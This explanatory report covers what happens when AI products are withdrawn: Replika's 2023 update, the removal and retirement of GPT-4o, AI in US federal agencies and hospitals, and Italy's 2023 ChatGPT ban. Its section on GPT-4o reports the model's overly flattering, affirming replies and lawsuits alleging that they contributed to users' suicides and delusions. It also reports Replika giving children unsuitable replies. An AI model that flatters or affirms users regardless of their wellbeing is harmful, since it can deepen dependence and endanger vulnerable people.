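Someone who treats a chatbot as a friend or partner may not want a substitute, even a more capable one, whereas staff who lose an AI tool at work can relearn the task or switch to another tool. Companies have twice restored a chatbot after its users grieved in public: Luka in 2023, after it changed the companion app Replika, and OpenAI in 2025, after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-4o again six months later and did not restore it.

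### How many people use AI as a companion

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, also found a share of more than a third in 11 countries. Most of the young people with a companion said they opened up to it more readily than to certain friends or family members (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

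People also become attached to general assistants such as ChatGPT, which companies sell mainly for other purposes. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with these assistants. A third of those, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the AI a friend.

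Most young people with AI companions would probably not grieve if their chatbot disappeared. "Companion" can mean anything from an occasional chat to a daily romance, and in most countries Gallup surveyed, young people most often rated the quality of their AI companionship as medium. Almost half of Australians with AI companions rated it high, compared with only 12% of Poles with AI companions. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

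Survey respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The survey can't show whether lonely people turn to AI or AI makes people lonelier. Either way, a withdrawal would affect people who are already lonelier than others.

### How attachment to one model forms

A companion chatbot is always available, answers at once, adapts to the user and seems to care. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that these qualities set it apart from a television character or a favourite brand, which can't respond to a fan personally. The chatbot also tends to affirm what the user tells it. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a clinical psychologist says that feeling accepted raises oxytocin and dopamine, and that a chatbot can provide this feeling when no person does.

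*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* cites a 12-week study of 25 Replika users by Skjuve and colleagues, which found that most relationships with the chatbot developed gradually. Over months, a user builds up shared jokes, projects and ways of working with a chatbot. Practical habits and affection often go together. Among the posts that defended GPT-4o because of its personalised help or a shared history, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship.

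A consistent tone makes a chatbot seem like the same individual over time. De Freitas and colleagues draw on research showing that people give more weight to moral character and personality than to memories when deciding whether someone is still the same person after a change. A provider could therefore copy every past conversation to a new model, and the user might still feel they were talking to a stranger. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) quotes a GPT-4o user who had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

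De Freitas and colleagues tested whether users would also mourn after an improvement. They asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate their mourning for the original companion on a 100-point scale. The average was 14 when nothing had changed, 21 when the companion had become better at understanding language, and 40 when it could also talk to thousands more people and be in love with hundreds of them. Participants in both upgrade groups agreed that the new version was technically more capable.

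These were reactions to an imagined update, and reactions to a real one may differ. But they suggest that users can accept a better model if the relationship feels the same. Providers may find that hard to achieve. Many users called GPT-4o's successors cold, yet *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT generations, concluded that the difference was not in empathy. Apparently a successor can match the old model on a quality that researchers measure and still seem to users like a different persona.

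### Replika's update in 2023

Replika's users set up a virtual friend, partner or mentor and talk to it by text or voice. The app is free but earned about $2 million a month from extra features in early 2023, according to Inquirer Technology's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. Subscribers paid $19.99 a month or less and could engage in erotic role-play with the chatbot. Roughly half of all users were in a romantic relationship with it.

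On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the company behind the Replika chatbot, to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy. The order (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, 2023) cited press tests in which Replika gave children wholly unsuitable replies. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it did not block users who said they were under age. The Garante also found that Luka's privacy policy failed to explain how it used children's data, and that children could not legally agree to a contract for such a service. It gave Luka 20 days to report what it had done to comply.

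Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. When users tried to start it, the chatbot replied "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The order covered only users in Italy, so much of the distress was among people it didn't cover.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let users return to the earlier version of their companion, but only if they had joined before 1 February. According to Garante privacy's *AI*, the Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, Luka challenged the fine in court, and the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

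### What researchers measured among Replika users

De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people from Reddit communities about Replika. Respondents rated eight relationships by how close they felt, how much they could count on the other party and how satisfied they were. On all three measures, they rated Replika above a close friend and below only a close family member. These users were unusually devoted. They may also have been isolated, since they felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands.

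Another 120 users, recruited with the help of Replika's chief executive, imagined that things they were fond of had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale of how much they would mourn each loss, they gave Replika 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. They expected to be as disappointed to lose a favourite app as to lose Replika, but to mourn the app less. This suggests that their mourning ratings reflected more than annoyance at losing a useful product.

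To study the real event, the researchers collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023, and used software to classify the mood of each post.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts that mention mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
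| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

After Replika removed erotic role-play, negative posts rose from about a quarter of the total to well over a third. The removal very likely caused the rise, since no similar rise occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. But upset users are more likely to post, and the figures can't show what share of all users suffered. Even after the update, fewer than one post in a hundred mentioned mental health problems. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad and found that 40 linked the sadness to the total loss of the companion.

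An experiment with 320 users of various companion apps then tested Luka's remedy of letting users return to the old version. Participants who imagined that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested rated their mourning at 51, compared with 8 for those whose companion had not changed. When the company also offered a way back, mourning after the cold update was 39, only about a quarter lower.

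### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model too flattering. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without notice, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Some users complained of broken workflows, and others felt they had lost someone. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that suddenly removing models that people relied on for their work "was a mistake". Within three days of GPT-5's launch he had promised to bring GPT-4o back, and paying users regained access.

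OpenAI then restricted the model without removing it. In September 2025, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. O'Brien and colleagues recommend such partial measures, but this one took GPT-4o away from some users in the emotional conversations they valued it for most.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. Developers could still use the model through the API, which gave some users a partial fallback. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they set up their own versions.

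OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Press reports applied that share to an estimated 800 million weekly users and got 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got 100,000. Using daily users fits OpenAI's wording better, but 100 million seems low because it would mean that only one in nine of the product's about 900 million weekly users used it on a given day. The true number probably lies between the two.

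Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so the tiny share of all users who chose it was a larger share of those with access. OpenAI had just over 50 million personal subscribers that month. If everyone who chose GPT-4o was a personal subscriber, they made up between 0.2% and 1.6% of that group.

### What the protesters wanted

Users had started protesting under the hashtag #Keep4o in August 2025. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional bond with the model, 13% described reliance on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Speakers of other languages were distressed too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had lost "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning.

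Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in decisions (28% compared with 15%). Among posts with words such as "forced", the share was 52%, though the sample was very small (31 posts). Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. Giving users notice and options might therefore reduce demands for rights without easing grief.

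Few users in Lai's sample talked about moving to another service. In Lai's account, they saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so their only response was to press the company to restore it. The larger analysis in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. It also found little interest in alternatives, which were the main topic of only 2% of the posts with clear content.

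Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Of the posts that made a demand, nearly half called on OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and slightly fewer asked for access to the model. About a fifth objected to changes in the model's behaviour, such as the switching in sensitive conversations, and only 1% wanted compensation or other redress. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the posts and the checks on its accuracy are not yet complete.

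A petition to keep GPT-4o reached 21,900 signatures, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). That equals 3% of the higher estimate of daily users and 22% of the lower one, although some who signed may not have used the model daily. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) mentions a woman who told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry.

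### The same model in court

While some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, others sued OpenAI over it. On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had killed themselves. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた* (誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese record of corporate controversies). By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the company faced eight lawsuits over the model's overly affirming replies, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026).

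These are allegations, and a death after long conversations with a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. But the behaviour at issue in court, the model's tendency to affirm whatever a user told it, closely resembles the warmth that other users wanted to keep. The plaintiffs and those users may both be right, if the same behaviour comforts most people and endangers a few. In that case, the provider can't rely on user satisfaction to detect the danger, and the people most at risk may be among those who most oppose the withdrawal.

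OpenAI had some evidence of the problem before it restored GPT-4o, since it had already had to reverse the overly flattering update of April 2025. After restoring the model, it said GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", but it still let paying users choose GPT-4o until February 2026.

### Why the protest worked only once

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
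|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Use of GPT-4o | Default model until that day | 0.1% of users chose it each day |
| Successor | GPT-5, new that day | GPT-5.2, with a choice of tones and controls for warmth and enthusiasm |
| Result | Return within days for paying users | No return to ChatGPT |

The protest failed in February even though posting under #Keep4o peaked around the final retirement, at a higher level than in August. In August, OpenAI had upset two groups overnight, and people who had lost a tool for their work complained alongside people who had lost a companion. By February, nearly everyone had moved to newer models, so fewer other customers had a reason to join in.

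OpenAI says the earlier complaints shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it gave more personality and more settings. That made it easier to argue that users had a replacement, although many protesters disagreed. Any who found comfort in GPT-5.1 soon lost it too, because OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

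The 15 days' notice probably mattered less. It let people say goodbye and save their conversations, but Platformer had argued after the August backlash that users deserve at least several months' notice, except where a model risks catastrophic harm. The lawsuits may have mattered more, because they made the model costlier to keep. The OECD's summary presents them as the reason for the retirement, while OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them. All these conditions changed between August and February, so comparing the two attempts can't show which condition was decisive.

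A small group of attached users can therefore delay a withdrawal, but they probably need allies to block one. Users won a delay easily in August because OpenAI still had the model and could restore it at little expense. A provider that had found a dangerous fault would have a much stronger reason to refuse a delay, and no time to prepare a warmer successor or wait for most users to move on.

Both companies ended up limiting the old version to a group that could only shrink or grow slowly. Luka kept it for people who had already joined, and OpenAI kept it for subscribers who took the extra step of selecting it. This makes a later shutdown less disruptive because few new users become attached. But the people who rely most on the model also keep using it longest, which is a serious drawback if the model is harming them.

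## AI in government agencies and healthcare

Unlike companion app users, veterans waiting for disability payments and patients in emergency departments have no say in which AI system is used, but they can be harmed if it stops. Public bodies and hospitals also tend to need longer than ordinary companies to replace a system.

A US federal agency can't start using a new AI system until an official accepts its security risks and grants it an authorization to operate. The agency may also lack the money for an unforeseen replacement, because federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

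Staff who decide a claim or treat a patient may also be legally required to show years later what they did and why, even if the AI system that helped them is gone. But federal staff who use AI for "personal convenience" don't have to follow the rules on keeping records, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026).

### Federal uses of AI

Most US agencies, excluding the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, which Brookings calculates is 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% rise from 2024 because it uses a lower 2024 count of 1,757.

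Part of the growth in disclosed government AI use comes from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total grew by about half.

The inventory also includes plans and experiments. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reports that agencies had piloted or deployed only 1,818 of the uses. Among uses with a known stage, Brookings found nearly 60% in a pilot or an earlier phase. Agencies had already retired another 9% of all entries, so roughly a third were in regular operation. An agency can usually end a pilot without much trouble because the old way of working is still in place.

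### Assistants for office staff

By the end of 2025, more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot, an official said at an event covered by FedScoop. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits to veterans, has signed up more than 95,000 users for its chatbot, VA GPT. They report saving two to three hours a week, according to MeriTalk. In Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026), a State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves about two hours a week.

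A British trial produced a similar figure. In late 2024, the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and they reported saving 26 minutes a day. In the trial's 2025 report, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it. But when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot pilot, it found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. As with METR's programmers, users may expect a greater loss from giving up the tool than their employer would notice.

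On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over their military use. The Treasury had about 100 engineers coding with Claude, and a spokesman said they switched easily to other tools, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The Office of Personnel Management had barely started using Claude and expected no effect. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to use ChatGPT or Gemini instead.

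The State Department moved StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days. The switch moved the chatbot's knowledge cutoff back from June 2025 to May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). Employees who had built customised assistants on Claude had until 6 March to move them. The switch was probably fast largely because StateChat already worked with several models. Two Claude chatbots at NASA had no obvious substitute, but one was a pilot and the other was only planned.

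The spokespeople who said the switch was easy worked for the administration that had ordered it, so they had reason to play down any trouble. But the agencies already had access to approved rival models, and most of the work was drafting, summarising and coding. For these uses, d in the withdrawal formula was a few days at most, and g was the difference between two good assistants.

### Systems that process cases

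The VA also uses an AI system, Automated Decision Support, to gather evidence for individual disability claims. A former VA official told The War Horse that gathering evidence used to take up about 86% of the time a claim was pending. VA staff still decide the rating, which determines how much the veteran receives. If the system stopped, the VA could still decide claims, but veterans would probably wait longer for their money.

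Another VA tool fills in forms about veterans' exposure to toxic substances, using information already in their records. It has helped with more than 181,000 forms and saved an estimated 54,581 hours of work, Military Times reports. That is 18 minutes a form, or about a year's work for 30 people. VA GPT would save 190,000 hours in a single week if each of its 95,000 users saved two hours. But the form tool may be harder to replace, because a new one would need access to veterans' records and tests on real cases, whereas another chatbot could draft emails immediately.

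Other agencies use AI at similar points in their work. Brookings reports that about half of the AI uses listed by the Social Security Administration help with services and benefits. At the Department of Justice, law enforcement accounts for about 62% of the AI uses in operation, while most pilots and planned uses are for administration and IT, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

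Withdrawing an AI product can also benefit people outside the agency. Immigration officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by comparing photographs with a database. If the app were withdrawn, the officers would lose time, but it could no longer misidentify anyone.

### Rules for stopping a system

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, anticipated the withdrawal of AI products in two memos it issued in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), known as M-25-21, covers "high-impact AI", which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision.

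Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for such systems. They must test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and, where appropriate, a way to appeal. If a system falls short, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Small, temporary pilots are exempt.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to justify the waiver in writing, renew it every year and report it to OMB. The exception is reasonable, since stopping a safety system abruptly could hurt people. But it also means the more an agency depends on a substandard system, the stronger its case for keeping it.

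OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, tells agencies to write contracts that protect them against lock-in. A supplier might have to hand over data and models in a portable form, share its technical knowledge and give the agency rights to code written under the contract. OMB also encourages agencies to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, and to require suppliers to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

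These terms lower M, the cost of migration, but the replacement still needs its own authorization to operate. The terms apply only to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memo, and to later renewals, so many older systems lack them. This matters because contractors helped develop 72% of agencies' fully deployed AI uses whose origin is known, according to Brookings.

### What agencies have stopped

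Agencies stopped some AI systems around the 2026 risk management deadline, but apparently depended on few of them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done. The VA retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, which left 90 in operation. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that failed the standards, but did not say how many, and NASA said it had removed such uses from its inventory. The State Department's inventory listed one high-impact pilot as retired, although a spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing.

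None of these agencies described a backlog or an interrupted service. The VA's inventory doesn't explain why individual systems ended, as Military Times notes, so some may have stopped for other reasons.

Agencies can also avoid the rule by reclassifying a system. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Across the government, agencies listed 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that they had judged not to be. Many argued that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Some of these judgements may be correct, but that wording makes it easy for an agency to keep a system it doesn't want to fix.

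Gaps in the available records make it hard to check the safeguards on high-impact AI systems. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The rules may also be loosening. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). In October, the Department of Homeland Security let its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI directive, including its bans on certain uses (FedScoop, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, 2026).

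### How fast doctors and hospitals took up AI

The share of American doctors who use AI at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, according to American Medical Association (AMA) surveys reported by TechTarget. The AMA's headline figure for 2026 is 81%, but that includes doctors who are only aware of AI in their practice, according to Becker's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years*. The AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* breaks the answers down by task.

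| Task | Doctors using AI for it, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Doctors' use of AI grew fastest for looking things up, which they can do with almost any assistant or without one. Their use of it to help with diagnosis, where a withdrawal might affect patients directly, grew much more slowly.

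Radiologists started using AI earlier because AI that reads scans predates ChatGPT. *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo and colleagues, 2024) reports that 48% of surveyed European Society of Radiology members used AI, up from 20% in a 2018 survey. Fewer than 600 people responded, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to do so.

In 2023, 65% of American hospitals also used models that predict which patients will get worse, and 79% of those hospitals relied on models from the company that supplied their electronic records, according to research by Nong and colleagues cited in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*. A hospital that loses such a model can't easily buy another, because the replacement has to work inside the same record system. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* found from a later survey that more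 hospitals now use generative AI than predictive models.

### What AI scribes save

An AI scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the patient's record. The doctor then has to check, correct and sign it.

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA Health to one of two AI scribes, DAX or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Nabla cut the time spent on each note by about 9.5% compared with the usual way, while DAX made no significant difference. DAX improved scores on a questionnaire about well-being and burnout by 2.8 points and Nabla by 2.7, and DAX also reduced how demanding doctors found the work, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review of digital tools. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced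 their answers about well-being but is less likely to explain the time measurements.

The review also cites a larger study without random assignment, in which clinicians with a scribe spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system for every eight hours of appointments and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. These modest gains suggest that doctors value scribes as much for making the day less tiring as for saving time.

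### A hospital loses its scribe

Suppose a hospital group has 500 clinicians who each see patients for eight hours a day with an AI scribe, and the scribe stops working one morning. If losing it reverses the average time saving, each clinician needs 13.4 more minutes a day. Across the group, that adds up to 112 hours a day, or 2.8% of the time clinicians spend with patients.

On the first day without the scribe, doctors type or dictate their notes. The hospital's record system still works, and signed notes are safe there. But the scribe's supplier may hold recordings and unsigned drafts, and if nobody can retrieve them, doctors have to write those notes from memory. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that when 14 emergency departments introduced a scribe, doctors finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted and 6 hours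 earlier for those they sent home. Without it, notes could be delayed, and a ward doctor might have to phone the emergency department to ask what happened to a new patient.

After a month of 20 working days, the extra work adds up to about 2,200 hours. The group might also see about 245 fewer patients a week (plausibly 85 to 405). It could hire human scribes or pay for more dictation software, and some doctors would finish their notes at home.

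If an AI scribe is withdrawn because it made mistakes, somebody also has to look for them in old notes. The VA would struggle to do that for notes drafted with its general chatbots. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the VA had no way to label or trace AI-written notes. Staff were using VA GPT and Copilot Chat to draft notes and summarise care. The VA had classed its dedicated scribe, which does similar work, as high-impact, but not these chatbots. It agreed to evaluate whether they need the same safeguards.

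If the scribe is permanently unavailable, the hospital group has to choose another. It needs a security review, a connection to its record system and a contract that covers patient privacy. In a randomised trial, clinicians had noticeably different experiences with different scribes. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, which describes how one health system chose its scribe through a pilot, therefore recommends that each health system evaluate the tools itself. At the VA, a new scribe would also need an impact assessment, an independent review and an authorization to operate. These steps would probably take months, but patients could still get care in the meantime.

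Losing an AI scribe can be compared with losing a whole record system, which takes away far more than draft notes. In May 2024, a cyberattack cut off the American hospital chain Ascension from its electronic records. Staff worked on paper, some hospitals diverted ambulances, and restoring access everywhere took about five weeks. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) found that ransomware attacks on American hospitals reduced the number of patients treated by about a fifth in the first week, and that patients already in hospital when an attack began were more likely to die there. Doctors who lose a scribe can still see test results, allergies and prescriptions, so the harm should be much smaller.

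### Which uses are hard to withdraw

Some imaging tools are much harder to give up than an AI scribe, because hospitals can use them to replace part of the staff's work. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every scan. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported on a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women in which AI sorted the scans by risk and only the riskiest went to two radiologists. This cut readings by 44%. A programme that had staffed itself around this method and then lost the AI would need nearly 80% more readings from its radiologists. If they couldn't keep up, women would wait longer for results, and some cancers would be treated later.

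| Use | Best fallback | How hard to withdraw today |
|---|---|---|
| General office chatbot | Another approved model | Easy |
| AI scribe | Typing, dictation or human scribes | Tiring for staff, but manageable |
| Software that warns of patients getting worse | Regular checks and older scoring rules | Moderate, and slow to replace |
| Tools that gather evidence for benefit claims | Claims staff | Moderate, but hard if staff have left |
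| AI that replaces a second reader of scans | More radiologists | Hard |

These ratings are judgements, because nobody has published a measurement of what happens when an agency or hospital loses one of the last three. The same software can also fall into different rows depending on how it is used. For example, if AI only marks suspicious spots on a scan that two radiologists still read, the hospital can switch it off the same day.

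Staff cuts can move a system from one row of the table to another without any change in the software. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop had become "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", Will reports. He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with few permissions and constant monitoring. Those limits reduce the damage a faulty agent can do, but the department would still need people to take over the agent's work when it has to be switched off.

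## Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT and what researchers measured

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. Users had no notice, while people in neighbouring countries kept their access. Estimates of the effect on programmers range from no overall change to a halving of one kind of output for two days. Researchers have not yet measured what a hospital loses when its scan-reading AI stops.

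### The order and the return

On 20 March 2023, a data breach at OpenAI affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later, the president of the Garante, the authority that had acted against Replika in February, issued an urgent order against OpenAI. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting large amounts of personal data to train its models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) adds that ChatGPT sometimes gave inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages, although OpenAI offered it only to users over 13.

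The order required OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI complied by blocking them, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales. Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder (2023)). TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reports that Italy was the first Western democracy to block ChatGPT. Within days, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini said he hoped the young people and companies who used ChatGPT for work would soon get it back.

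On 12 April, the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month (Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023)). The company had to explain how it used personal data and ask users their age. It also had to let people correct or delete false information about themselves and object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI had until the end of September to introduce a proper age verification system.

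OpenAI met the April conditions and restored access on 28 April, Fortune (2023) reported. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI gave all European users a form to opt out of having their chats used for training. The Garante's short ban therefore led to changes well beyond Italy.

The Garante continued its inquiry and fined OpenAI in November 2024. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled that decision on a point of jurisdiction, without examining whether OpenAI had broken privacy law (PPC Land (2026)).

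### A natural experiment

People who choose to use an AI tool may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead. Ideally, researchers would take the tool away from people at random. The Garante unintentionally did something similar when it acted without warning and for privacy reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's economic effects. Economists call such an event a natural experiment.

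They analysed it with a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in Italy and subtracts the change in similar countries over the same period. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They looked at the Monday and Tuesday before the ban and the first Monday and Tuesday after it began. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the share who released a new version of some software on a given day changed as follows:

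- Austria and France: up 0.2 percentage points
- Italy: down 1.0 point
- Estimated effect of the ban: −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2 points

The method assumes that without the ban, outcomes in Italy would have changed by as much as they did in the other countries. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether outcomes followed similar trends before the ban. They also have to account for anything else that differed between the countries in those weeks, such as public holidays.

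### A drop of half for two days

On an average day, only 2.4% of these developers released anything, so a fall of 1.2 percentage points is about half. The paper's summary misleadingly describes this as a 50% drop in output. Total activity on GitHub and two broader measures of output did not change significantly. Developers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

The estimate also rests on very few events. About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so a drop of 1.2 percentage points on each of two days means about 23 fewer occasions on which a developer released something. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly a tenth to one of nine tenths. Some developers may have only postponed a release.

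From that Wednesday on, the difference between Italy and the other countries was no longer significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that developers had spent the first two days finding ways around the ban. One way is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Another is Tor, free software that hides a user's location by passing traffic through a chain of other computers.

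On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 percentage points on the paper's scale, and the increase faded over the next three days. Use of Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for firewalls to identify, rose by about 9% over the week. The timing fits the explanation, but the data don't show whether the developers who stopped releasing software were the people searching for VPNs.

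Atlas VPN, a VPN provider, reported that VPN installations in Italy on 1 April were five times the March average, according to S News. But a VPN didn't restore access to ChatGPT for everyone. Accounts registered in Italy might not work through a VPN, so some users needed a new account, and many companies prohibit VPNs on their networks.

### No overall drop in a larger sample

The same two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced their first paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it began. They ended the study period before Good Friday and checked that Italian developers had not behaved unusually before Easter the previous year.

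Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output. The exception was that the share of developers who closed an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) on a given day fell by about a third.

Developers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to do some productive work on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these less experienced users had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. They cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and people often didn't notice. ChatGPT may also have been a distraction.

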